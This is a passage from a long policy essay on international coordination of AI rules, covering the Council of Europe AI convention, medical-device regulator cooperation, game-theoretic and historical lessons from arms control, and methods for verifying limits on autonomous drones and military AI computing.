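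By October 2026 the convention had 21 signatories, among them the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan. Fifteen were member states of the Council of Europe. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the Dutch government's record of the treaty, listed only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. Signing a treaty this flexible without ratifying it gives a country's courts no new duty. The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three member states. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the four ratifications still needed must come from member states.

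### What medical regulators share

Medical-device regulators have cooperated more closely without a treaty. In January 2025 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, whose members include the American, European, Chinese, Japanese and Brazilian authorities, published ten principles for machine learning in devices. Under the principles, makers should keep training data separate from test data, judge how clinicians and software perform together, and monitor the software after release. The principles are not binding, but they give makers a single description of good evidence to work from. Regulators can agree on them easily because rivalry between countries is weak in medicine.

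Five countries go further and share inspections. Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, one audit of a maker's quality controls can serve regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States, which saves repeated visits to the same factory. Each regulator still judges for itself whether a device is safe enough to allow.

Mutual recognition means countries accept each other's checks. In its narrow form, inspectors in country B test a product against country A's rules, which leaves A's restriction intact. In its broad form, A accepts an approval that B gave under its own rules. If B approves products faster, manufacturers will apply there and A's review will lose its purpose, so the looser rule spreads. The safety record of devices approved first in Europe shows why this can be dangerous.

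Recognition can also end for reasons unrelated to safety. Switzerland aligned its medical device law with the EU's, but their mutual recognition of devices lapsed in May 2021 amid a dispute over the wider treaty between them. Swiss makers then had to appoint representatives in the EU and relabel their products, though the products were as safe as before. AI software may also perform worse outside the places where its maker tested it, so a regulator can accept a foreign trial as evidence and still ask for a short local test. This is quicker than starting again and safer than accepting the foreign approval outright.

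### Certifying whole states

Trager and colleagues propose a stronger system for civilian AI. An International AI Organization would certify states, and national regulators would deal with firms. Certified states would refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to sell those states specialised chips. Aviation already has a similar system. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well each state supervises its airlines, and if American regulators find that a country falls short of the organization's standards, they can bar that country's airlines from flying to the United States.

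The auditors would check whether a state had put the common standards into law and could enforce them. They might also check results, as the Financial Action Task Force does when it assesses states' work against money laundering. In one version, states would license the most powerful models, the firms that train them and large data centres. Those licences would largely regulate how AI is built, but Trager and colleagues say the approach could apply more broadly. For medical software, an auditor could check whether a state's regulator had ever withdrawn a faulty product. Small states without the staff to monitor firms could ask the organisation to do it for them.

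Unlike the Brussels effect, certification could in principle apply to a court's own software. The organisation would certify the whole state, so it could bar a state from all trade in AI unless it kept human judgment in criminal trials. Governments would probably resist this, because they guard control of their courts closely and an unfair trial in one country rarely harms people in another. They would agree much more easily on a standard for traded medical software.

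The more of the world market that joins the agreement, the more a state loses by staying out. Suppose compliance costs a state 4 a year, and its firms earn 10 a year from selling AI abroad, spread evenly over the world market. If certified states make up 60% of that market, staying out costs 6 in lost sales, so the state should join. If a member with 25% of the market then leaves, staying out costs only 3.5, so the state should leave too, which weakens the remaining members' incentive to stay. Trager and colleagues recognise the risk of such a cascade and suggest making the import and export limits a condition of certification, so that governments enforce the rules by default and need political effort to stop. This makes members more reliable, but it makes the agreement harder to start and more fragile if a key state leaves.

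The analogy with aviation is weakest for the great powers. They all want safe flights, but Trager and colleagues accept that their interests in regulating AI diverge. A state might use inspections to learn a rival's industrial secrets, which is one reason for leaving firms to national regulators. States would also find it hard to refuse AI from America or China, because they would lose many of the best models. Software is harder to stop at a border than an aircraft, since a hospital can download a model without it passing through customs. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, expects countries with similar interests to form clubs, while differences between governments push them towards isolation. Trager and colleagues also suggest that a small group of states might have to go first. A club could work for medical devices, whose makers seek approval openly, long before it worked for software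 in general.

### Do common rules prevent useful experiments?

If every country adopted the same rule, nobody would find out whether a different one worked better, and a mistaken rule would be harder to notice. In 1932 the American judge Louis Brandeis defended the freedom of a single state to try new policies without risk to the rest of the country. Utah is running such an experiment by letting AI renew prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. If every state required that approval, none would learn whether it prevents enough errors to justify the delay.

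Defenders of coordination can reply that states may agree on a minimum and still set different rules above it. The Framework Convention lets parties adapt how they apply its principles to their legal systems and protect people further, and it calls on them to enable supervised testing. Trager and colleagues would also let governments choose how to meet the common standards. Some harmonisation also makes experiments more useful. If Sweden and Brazil both count cancers found within two years of a clear mammogram, each can learn from the other's results, but if one counts them for only a year, its software will look better than it is.

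The reply only partly answers the objection, because a minimum standard still forbids experiments that fall below it, and these are often the boldest ones. Utah, for example, would need an exception to a rule that doctors approve every prescription renewal. An agreement could allow such exceptions for a limited number of patients if the state can stop the trial quickly and publishes the results, including errors.

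## When rival states keep to limits on a weapon

Rival armies have far more to gain from breaking a limit than medical regulators do, yet some have kept to limits for decades, even while fighting each other. Dealing with each other repeatedly can explain this if both sides care enough about what happens after a breach is discovered.

### How much the future has to count

In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, a state gets 3 a round if both sides restrain themselves, 5 if it alone uses the weapon and 1 if both use it. Let d be the weight a state gives the next round compared with the present one. It is below 1 because governments are impatient and because the rivalry may end. Lasting restraint is worth 3 + 3d + 3d² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − d). A state that cheats gets 5 once. If its rival then uses the weapon in every later round, the cheat gets 1 from then on, so cheating is worth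 5 + d/(1 − d). Restraint is at least as good if

d ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The numerator is what the cheating state gains immediately, and the denominator is how far its payoff falls when the rival responds. If the rival takes n rounds to detect the cheating, the cheating state collects 5 in each of those rounds, and the condition becomes dⁿ ≥ 0.5.

| Rounds before the rival responds | Smallest weight that supports restraint |
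|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 8 | 0.92 |
| 14 | 0.95 |

When each round lasts a year, a government that gives next year 0.8 of this year's weight will keep to the limit if cheating is detected within three years, but not if detection takes four.

This result assumes that the rival always finds out eventually. If it instead has a chance q of catching the cheat in each round, the condition becomes d ≥ 1/(1 + q), so a 25% chance requires a weight of at least 0.8 and a 5% chance requires about 0.95. Inspectors therefore don't need to be certain of catching a cheat, but a state that could hide its breach forever would have no reason to stop.

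The response also has to last. If the rival used the weapon for one round and then returned to restraint, the cheat would gain 2 now and lose 2 a round later, which is worthwhile for any government that prefers the present. A two-round response deters cheating if d is at least 0.62. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research institute, doubts that the US government would respond at all. It argues that Washington avoids acting on violations to protect the negotiating process, and keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. Each year of delay adds as much to n as a year in which the cheating goes undetected.

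The calculation also assumes that the two sides are equal. If one state would get 9 instead of 5 from cheating, it needs a weight of at least 0.75 to keep to the limit. If the other state cannot respond to cheating, no weight is high enough.

The formula also leaves out the payoff of 0 that the honest side gets while its rival cheats. It shows whether a state gains by cheating, but not how much the victim loses before it responds. Over four rounds of cheating, the honest side gets 12 less than it would under joint restraint. A government that could lose a war in that time will not rely on its rival's patience, however high it believes d to be.

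### Why enemies agree, and why they rarely do

The economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin argued in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) that enemies have interests in common. Both want to avoid a war that neither intends, to limit the damage if war comes, and to spend less on preparing for it. They can act on these interests through treaties, informal understandings, or steps that one side takes alone. By this reasoning, rival states are likely to limit AI uses that could start an accidental war, such as weapons that return fire across a border without human approval, but much less likely to limit uses whose only drawback is that they help one side win.

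Rival states can share an interest in limiting a weapon and still disagree on the terms. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* credits Schelling with identifying the tension between the shared benefits of cooperation and each side's wish for the best deal. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), governments negotiate for disarmament, stability and advantage, often all at once. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 shows how unequal terms can undermine an agreement. It allowed Japan three tons of large warships for every five that Britain and the United States each had. Japan resented the ratio and announced in the mid-1930s that it would let the treaty expire. A country that leads in military AI will similarly favour limits that preserve its lead, and one that is catching up will refuse them.

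Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states refuse to let in enough inspectors to expose cheating because the inspectors would also see things that would help the inspecting state in a war. In their model, perfect inspections would make a deal possible however tempting it was to cheat, because the honest side could respond as quickly as it would have without a deal, and both sides would save the cost of arming.

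Suppose that each visit per year adds 10 percentage points to the chance of catching a cheat, and that the other side needs a 40% chance before it will sign, so at least four visits are required. If the host can allow six before the visitors learn enough to make an attack attractive, the two sides can agree on four, five or six. If the host can allow only three, they cannot agree, although both would be better off with a deal. In Coe and Vaynman's main model, one side might arm and the other watches, but the main results are the same in their online appendix, where both sides can arm.

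After the 1991 Gulf War, the office that had hidden Iraq's weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, so anyone who inspected it would learn how to reach him. Iraq obstructed inspectors at such sites even after it had suspended the programmes, and the United States took this as a sign that the programmes were continuing. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but not aircraft or armies, because checking those limits would have required inspectors. The British Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how small its stocks of war material were.

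Under this theory, a limit on an AI weapon will fail if a rival can check compliance only by reading the targeting software, because that code may also reveal how to defeat the weapon.

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, trace the problem to how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military form from its civil one and how widely armies and businesses use it. Inspectors have to look more closely when the two forms look alike, and looking closely reveals more secrets when the technology is widely used. Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 technologies and compared the results with the history of negotiations.

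| | Narrow use | Use almost everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Military form easy to recognise | Long-range missiles since 1970: few obstacles to limits | Warships and tanks: limits with spying or restricted inspections |
| Military form hard to recognise | Nuclear fuel: limits with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, space systems: almost no limits |

They call the bottom right corner the "dead zone" and expect military AI to fall into it. In their view, states will struggle to control AI even after understanding its effects, because the difference between a civil and a military system may lie deep in the code. They recommend limiting behaviour instead of capabilities, although a state can then respond only after the damage is done. Most restrictions on use in this field limit behaviour, so the forecast is less bleak for them than for a ban on developing military AI.

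The two theories disagree about why the superpowers failed to freeze their missile forces in 1964 but agreed on limits in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe credit changes in the rockets themselves, as military missiles moved into underground silos while space rockets grew larger and stayed on open pads. Both changes happened in the same years, so this case cannot show which explanation is right. The answer matters for AI because better satellites will not help if two drones look identical and differ only in their software.

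In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) draw on attempts to control weapons since antiquity. States want a limit when a weapon seems horrible compared with its military value, though the military value usually matters more. A limit is more likely to work when the rule is clear, states can obey it in battle and check that others obey it, and few states have to join. Its legal form makes little difference. In wartime, states keep to a limit far more from fear that the enemy will break it too than from fear of condemnation.

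Submarine warfare shows why it matters whether forces can obey a limit. The law required a warship to warn a merchant ship before sinking it and to look after the crew. A submarine that surfaced to give a warning lost its only protection, and it had no room for survivors. Britain also armed its merchant ships and told them to fire on submarines that seemed hostile. In both world wars, Germany followed the rule at first and then abandoned it. A rule that an officer must approve every shot at an incoming missile would probably fail for the same reason.

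Scharre and Lamberth think a ban on all military AI is infeasible, partly because "no AI" is less clear than "no gas". They see more chance for limits on particular uses, defined by a weapon's purpose because its technical details will change. They also find that states have kept to outright bans better than to rules that allow a weapon against only some targets. Vaynman and Volpe's advice to limit behaviour fits this finding, provided the rule forbids one kind of behaviour without exceptions. A ban on AI decisions to launch nuclear weapons would meet that condition, but a requirement for "appropriate" human control would not.

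### Poison gas, 1899 to 1945

European powers agreed at The Hague in 1899 not to use projectiles whose only purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German soldiers opened 5,730 canisters and let the wind carry 170 tons of chlorine towards French lines, where it killed or injured about 6,000 troops. Germany argued that the agreement covered only projectiles, but it had already fired gas shells twice, without effect. Britain released chlorine at Loos five months after Ypres, and some of it blew back over British troops.

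Troops at Ypres noticed the gas within minutes, so slow detection cannot explain why the limit on gas failed. Each side gave little weight to the future because it wanted a quick way out of the stalemate, and nobody yet knew that gas would not provide one. Germany also feared that France would use gas first. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that mistaken American newspaper reports of a French gas shell may have increased that fear. Gas killed roughly 90,000 people in the war, less than 1% of the dead, and had little effect on the outcome.

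The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons but not their possession. Many governments declared that they would no longer be bound if an enemy used gas first. They were warning enemies of possible retaliation, and restraint in a repeated game depends on that threat.

In the Second World War, Britain, the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union each held tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas, but apart from a few isolated incidents in Poland, no one used gas on the battlefields of Europe. They gave up little by holding back, since they no longer expected gas to decide a battle and knew the enemy would retaliate. Britain's plans against a German invasion relied on explosive bombs for the beaches and kept gas for ports the enemy had occupied. General decency does not explain the restraint, since these countries bombed one another's cities.

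Germany also underestimated its lead in nerve agents. The Allies had none, but in 1943 the chemist Otto Ambros told Hitler that they could probably make them too.

The limit on gas protected only those who could retaliate. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, although both countries had joined the Geneva Protocol. Japan, which had signed but not ratified it, used gas in China. Neither Ethiopia nor China had gas of its own. In the Holocaust, Germany used gas chambers to murder people who had no means of retaliating. An agreement on autonomous weapons that rests on fear of retaliation would offer as little protection to states and armed groups without such weapons. It would also be harder to know when to retaliate, because soldiers at Ypres could see the gas cloud, but a tank crew under attack cannot tell whether a person or a machine chose their tank as a target.

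### Biological weapons after 1969

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons for the United States without asking for anything in return. Germs act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the attacker's own side. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and further work on germ weapons might have shown poorer countries how to build a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned development and stockpiling, but it has no inspectors. A member that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

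The Soviet Union signed the convention and secretly built a programme that eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at institutes that passed as civilian. In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. The United States voiced its suspicions, but Western governments had no detailed inside account until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989, 14 years after the convention took effect. With a delay that long, fear of discovery alone would have restrained only a government that valued each coming year at least 95% as much as the year before.

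Vaynman and Volpe can explain why this took so long. A plant that makes vaccines can closely resemble one that makes weapons. Biotechnology is the only technology in their dead zone with an arms control treaty, and they consider the treaty flawed because nobody could verify it. Scharre and Lamberth rank it among the most successful bans ever. The two pairs are judging different outcomes, as the treaty did not stop a superpower from cheating on a vast scale, but hardly any government has used biological weapons since.

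The United States lost little military power by abstaining from biological weapons, because it had never needed them to respond to a biological attack. But its restraint did not reassure the Soviet Union. Ken Alibek, a senior manager of the Soviet programme who later emigrated to America, wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. In a stag hunt, a state that restrains itself but cannot prove it may get the same response as a state that shows no restraint.

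### Blinding lasers

In October 1995, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) banned lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. Armies did not yet rely on them. The United States cancelled a laser weapon around that time, and a Chinese company had recently offered one, the ZM-87, for export. China accepted the ban in 1998 and the United States in 2009. Scharre and Lamberth report that no armed forces have fielded such weapons, though many could.

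Armies gave up little when states banned blinding laser weapons. They may still use lasers to measure distance, guide bombs or briefly dazzle an enemy, and they have many other ways to disable a soldier. The rule is also clear and narrow. Disgust at a new kind of injury helped the ban succeed, though it is not obvious why blinding is worse than killing, which the laws of war allow.

The ban on blinding laser weapons has no inspectors, and it can be hard for other states to tell whether it has been broken. In 2018 the United States complained that Chinese personnel in Djibouti had pointed lasers at its aircraft and caused two minor eye injuries. China denied it. Even if the complaint was right, it would not prove a breach, because the ban covers only lasers designed to blind, and a legal dazzler can injure an eye at close range. A limit can survive this uncertainty when breaking it brings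 little advantage.

The ban on blinding lasers is a poor guide to limits on autonomous weapons, because armies already use and value autonomous weapons, although campaigners often cite the ban as a model. It is a better precedent for uses of AI that armies can abandon without losing a battle.

### Intermediate-range missiles

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles, more than two-thirds of them Soviet.

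Coe and Vaynman use the negotiations to test their theory. In the talks of 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own factories. From 1985 the negotiators worked out a narrower plan, in which American inspectors would watch one Soviet missile plant with a sensor that could identify a banned missile as it left without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders concluded that their generals were resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The inspections were also temporary, ending in 2001.

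Soviet politics changed as well as the inspection plan, with Mikhail Gorbachev taking power in 1985. According to New Books Network's summary of *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Jane Vaynman argues that uncertainty after a change of leader can make rivals more willing to agree. Her argument is a useful correction to theories based on technology, since the missiles were much the same in 1987 as in 1983.

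Russia later broke the treaty. The United States dated the first tests of the banned missile to 2008, made a formal accusation in 2014 and withdrew in 2019. Russia denied the breach and accused the United States of violations of its own. The six years from the first test to the accusation correspond to a weight of 0.89, and the 11 years from the first test to the withdrawal correspond to 0.94. The delay fits the National Institute for Public Policy's complaint about Washington. But waiting was also less risky for the United States because the treaty did not cover missiles on its ships and aircraft.

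China was never a party to the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Russia complained in 2007 that the treaty left China free to build the missiles it banned, and American strategists later shared this concern. Admiral Harry Harris, the commander of American forces in the Pacific, told Congress in 2017 that about 95% of the missiles in China's rocket force would have violated the treaty if China had signed it. In the repeated game, suppose an outsider's missiles reduce the value of joint restraint from 3 to 2 and leave the other payoffs unchanged. The weight each member must place on future payoffs to keep to the treaty then rises from 0.5 to 0.75, although neither has become more hostile to the other. If the value of joint restraint falls below 1, both members prefer to end the treaty. Far more countries can build an armed drone today than could build these missiles in 1987, so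 an AI agreement between two or three powers would face this problem sooner.

After the treaty ended, Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro in November 2024, and the United States sent ground-launched missiles to Asia that the treaty would have banned. Russia also suspended its part in the transparency process under New START, the treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, in 2023, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*.

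### When restraint is cheap even if a rival cheats

In each of these cases, a state that held back had another way to do most of what the weapon did. It could use nuclear deterrence instead of germs, explosives instead of gas, dazzlers instead of blinding lasers, or missiles on ships instead of missiles on trucks. In the payoff table, a good substitute raises the result for a state that abstains alone. If that result rises from 0 to 2, the state does better by keeping its limit even when its rival cheats, because using the weapon too would bring it only 1.

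This protects the side that complies but removes part of the threat that deters the other side from cheating. A rival that knows the United States will not go back to making germ weapons has less to fear from being caught making them. The complying state then has to threaten something else, such as sanctions or more of the substitute weapon.

Restraint can also carry little risk when a state has no serious rival. Scharre and Lamberth describe how Japan's rulers moved the country's gunsmiths to one city from 1607 and paid them whether or not they made guns. For about 250 years Japan hardly used firearms in war, since it had no strong neighbours and little fighting at home. By contrast, Henry VIII restricted guns in England to the wealthy in 1523 but lifted the restriction when he went to war with France in 1543. When American warships arrived in Tokyo Bay in 1853, Japan's coastal cannons were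 more than 200 years old. Japan modernised its forces and caught up within about half a century, but the government that had restricted guns fell in 1867.

Some weapons are also dangerous to the side that uses them. Gas blew back on the attackers at Loos, and germs can spread to the attacker's own population. Armies have a similar reason to hold back from using unreliable autonomous weapons, but that reason will weaken as engineers improve the software.

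A nuclear power whose submarines can survive a first strike can keep AI out of launch decisions even if it suspects a rival has not. An army that gives up drones that search for their own targets beyond radio range has no equally good substitute, so it will keep to that limit against a strong enemy only if it expects to detect violations quickly.

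## How a state can show that it keeps a limit on AI use

Inspectors can check a limit on numbers by counting. Under START I, a 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, they made hundreds of visits in the first few years, and members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have declared 97 production facilities, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Inspectors can also use physical evidence to check some limits on use. For example, they can tell reactor fuel from bomb material by measuring how far a plant has enriched its uranium. In a data centre, however, they would find no physical trace that distinguishes permitted from forbidden computation, as *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out.

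A limit on autonomy in drones is also hard to check. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) consider a drone that can already find, track and rank targets and waits only for a person's "go" signal. Its owner could make it fully autonomous by changing a software setting. A ban on all armed drones would be easier to check, because bomb bays and weapon mounts are visible from outside. But Altmann (2024) concedes in *Verification Is Possible* that around 40 countries have armed drones and will not give them up soon.

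### One drone before, during and after an attack

Suppose two states agree that their drones may attack only targets that a person has chosen. An inspector visits an airbase and finds a drone with a camera, a radio and a small computer that can recognise vehicles. This equipment doesn't prove a breach, because the agreement allows terminal guidance, which needs the same parts. If she asks to read the software, the army will probably refuse, since an enemy could use the code to learn how to deceive the drone. Even if she reads it and finds that a person must approve each target, technicians can upload another version after she leaves. Altmann therefore thinks it practically impossible to confirm in advance that an armed drone cannot attack by itself.

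The parts a drone lacks are better evidence of whether it is autonomous. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, argues that a drone without a specialised AI chip is unlikely to be autonomous, and that one with no way to receive commands probably is. A state could prove its restraint by leaving out the chip, which is the easiest design limit to check. But its drones might then lose terminal guidance, which provides most of the military benefit of autonomy near the front.

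During an attack, the other side can watch the drones for signs of autonomy. A drone that turns towards a newly arrived truck within a fraction of a second has probably not waited for a person to decide. A swarm that splits into 40 groups that react separately would need an unlikely number of operators. Neither sign is conclusive. Drones on pre-programmed routes can look coordinated, and an army could hide autonomy by programming a delay of a few seconds, which would hardly matter against a parked truck.

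After an attack, investigators may be able to examine wreckage. In July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians when it exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Operators had directed it to the station and software chose the final target, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, which summarises a New York Times report. Developers had reportedly trained the software to recognise propane tanks. Investigators relied partly on the wreckage of other Russian drones, which had no antennas for remote control and carried Nvidia computers that cost a few hundred dollars.

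The missing antennas alone would not prove that the drone was autonomous, because a drone can also fly a pre-set route without them, as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* explains. The stronger evidence was code that listed the kinds of object the drone would attack. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that investigators could read this code because nobody had encrypted it. The next model's code could be encrypted, or destroyed by a self-destruct charge, so investigators may learn much less from it.

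In this case, people chose the petrol station and software chose the tank. Even readable code can't settle whether a person chose the target, because that depends on whether the station or the tank counts as the target. An agreement has to define this, and diplomats in Geneva were still negotiating theirs in September 2026, according to Asia Times.

The investigators in Zaporizhzhia also came from the side under attack, which gives Russia an easy reason to dismiss their findings. Outside investigations can also leave the facts in dispute. A UN report of March 2021 alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone in Libya had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers. The head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied that anyone had used the drone this way, and three years later Altmann still said only that early autonomous weapons may have operated there.

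### Checks before a war

A state can start by publishing its doctrine and the results of its legal reviews of new weapons. This reveals few secrets, but the state can lie or, like China, define the forbidden weapon so narrowly that its promise means nothing. Published doctrine is still some evidence, because an army has to train thousands of people in its real doctrine, and if that differed from the published version, the difference would be hard to keep secret. Gubrud and Altmann also propose that states make breaches a crime and require soldiers to report them.

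Foreign observers can attend exercises, as they already do under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency. They may see whether crews have time to approve attacks, but they will also learn about the host's tactics. The host can show them the human-controlled mode and practise the autonomous mode elsewhere. In 2013, Gubrud and Altmann expected large-scale testing of autonomous weapons to be hard to hide. That is less convincing now, because Russia is testing such systems in combat, and a Ukrainian drone expert told reporters that developers had trained the Zaporizhzhia system in virtual reality.

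Inspectors could also compare the number of weapons with the number of officers who approve their use, but they would need to know how quickly the weapons strike. If 60 drones strike within one minute and five officers approve the attacks, each officer has five seconds per target, which is too short for a real decision. If the same strikes take an hour, each officer has five minutes per target. A rule should therefore limit how many attacks an officer may approve in a given time, rather than the number of drones per officer. An army could evade the check by claiming to have more officers at another site. It might also refuse the check, because the figures would reveal how large an attack it can manage.

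A drone could also report which software it is running. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (2025) describes remote attestation, in which a trusted computer and a drone exchange cryptographic messages that confirm the drone's software. Some versions can check a whole swarm. Engineers designed the method to protect owners against hackers, but in arms control the owner is the one who might cheat, for example by letting the approved software answer the query while a second computer picks the targets.

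*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that states could attach secure devices to AI chips to prove to each other that their drones require a human decision, though it calls the idea speculative. An army might replace the device with an unrestricted chip once war began, and a rival would have to check the installation without learning too much about the rest of the drone. If the device can only report on the drone and not block it, the army can also stop the reports at any moment. That might be acceptable if both states want to keep proving their compliance and each can respond if the other stops.

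### Sealed records of each attack

Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, proposes checking that a person controlled each use of force instead of trying to prove that no autonomous weapons exist. He designed a scheme for this with Altmann.

1. The control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and who was responsible.
2. A "glass box", a device whose design is public, computes a hash of this record. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters any part of the record, and nobody can reconstruct the record from it. The box stores the hash with the time of the command.
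3. The station sends the hash and the time to a second glass box on the drone, which separately logs when the weapon fires.
4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation periodically collect the hashes, while the army keeps the records.
5. Months later, the organisation can ask for the record of a particular attack and compute its hash again. If the two hashes match, nobody has changed the record.

If the weapon fired before the operator's command, or the drone never received a hash, the army has to explain who ordered the attack. The scheme should still allow terminal guidance. An operator could choose a tank, the hash could reach the drone a second later, and the drone could hit the tank after jamming had cut the link. A drone that chose its own target beyond radio range would have no such hash. Many strike drones destroy themselves and the second box when they hit. Altmann suggests that these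 drones send their data to the station just before the attack, but the rules for them still need work.

The scheme protects secrets better than a software inspection would. Gubrud and Altmann say that a thief who stole the hashes would get only gibberish. That may be too optimistic, because the times stored with the hashes could show how often a unit attacks and when it rests. The full records are more sensitive, so Altmann would let the army withhold them until they no longer matter to the fighting, usually for no more than about a year. The delay makes cheating somewhat more attractive.

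A hash proves that a record is unchanged, but the original record could still be misleading. An officer could press the button for every target the software proposed. The video would show how long each target was on the screen, so inspectors could spot rushed approvals like those reported from Gaza. Gubrud and Altmann set a much stricter standard. They want commanders to have enough information to judge a target without relying on the machine's assessment, which would rule out much of the targeting software that armies already use.

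An army could also attack with drones that have no glass boxes. Those attacks would leave no hash, so an organisation that only checked the hashes it held would never find them. It would do better to pick 100 attacks at random from those that victims reported and ask the army for the record of each. If 5% of the reported attacks were autonomous, the sample would have a 99% chance of including at least one. If 1% were, the chance would be 63%, and if only one in 1,000 were, it would be about 10%. The scheme could therefore expose regular use of autonomous weapons but would probably miss occasional use. A missing record alone would not prove that the army had cheated, because the victim might have invented the attack or blamed the wrong army. Altmann acknowledges that researchers still need to study cheating systematically and test the equipment.

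### Methods designed for data centres

Much recent research on verifying AI agreements is about large-scale computing rather than particular uses of AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check how a state uses thousands of high-end chips over several months. The last column of the table below shows how far each method could also be used to check a unit that flies small drones.

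| Method | In a data centre | In a drone unit |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep a log of what they run | Possible in principle, but cheap chips may lack them |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips | Little use on a drone with one small computer |
| Power meters and other sensors | Measured use has to match declared use | Small uses disappear in the margin of error |
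| Whistleblowers | Staff report breaches | Useful if many soldiers know |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistent answers | Useful if many soldiers know |
| Intelligence | States spy on one another | Possible already |

Baker and colleagues say that their methods do not necessarily cover small-scale computing, and that small AI systems may often be enough for narrow military uses. They also expect that hardware-based methods could be circumvented until much more research is done. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which compares earlier proposals, assumes that states would gather their chips in monitored facilities. That cannot work for a computer that Nvidia sells to students and says it cannot track after sale. Barnett notes that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips for training but only a few to run. Finding every large data centre would therefore not reveal where an army uses the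 models it trained there.

These methods could still help with military systems that need a lot of computing, such as a large model that proposes targets for a whole front. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) concludes that, with substantial preparation, checking AI development on thousands of specialised chips need not be harder than the checks nuclear inspectors have already carried out. But inspectors who identified a model would still have trouble predicting its behaviour. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that methods for interpreting AI models do not yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept. This difficulty matters more for a rule that software must distinguish soldiers from civilians than for a rule that it must wait for approval.

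### Why courts and hospitals are easier to check

Courts already produce much of the evidence that an inspector would want. They publish many judgments, and the losing party has a strong reason to look for mistakes and can appeal. In war, the victim of a drone attack may not survive to complain, and the army holds the records. Hospitals keep patient files that an auditor can compare with later diagnoses, and device regulators collect reports of faults. Privacy limits access to these files, but an auditor can often work with anonymous copies, and sharing them would not give an enemy a military advantage.

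Many people would also know about some breaches. Baker and colleagues expect whistleblower programmes to work well for rules that plainly affect most employees' daily work. If a hospital stopped asking radiologists to read mammograms, every radiologist there would notice. But secretly changing the settings of a few drones might involve only a handful of technicians.

Courts have a problem similar to the software switch, because a judgment looks the same whether the judge studied the AI's draft or merely signed it. But a court can test its judges by planting errors in the drafts, which an army could hardly do with live targets. Other states also have little need to check, because there is so little rivalry between courts.

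### Signals that make restraint believable

States often agree to limits without any inspection. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) examines 128 arms control agreements and finds that nearly 40% have no oversight. States made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Gubrud and Altmann point out that states regularly respect some unverified bans, such as the one on expanding bullets. But those bullets, like blinding lasers, are of little use to armies. When a weapon is more useful, a state that cannot prove it is keeping a limit needs some other way to convince other states.

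*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes four kinds of costly signal. It considers an extreme case, in which the United States gains such a decisive advantage from AI that it could threaten other countries' survival and wants to convince them that it won't. The same kinds of signal apply to limits on drones, but some of the paper's pessimism does not, because an army with better drones still faces rivals that can retaliate.

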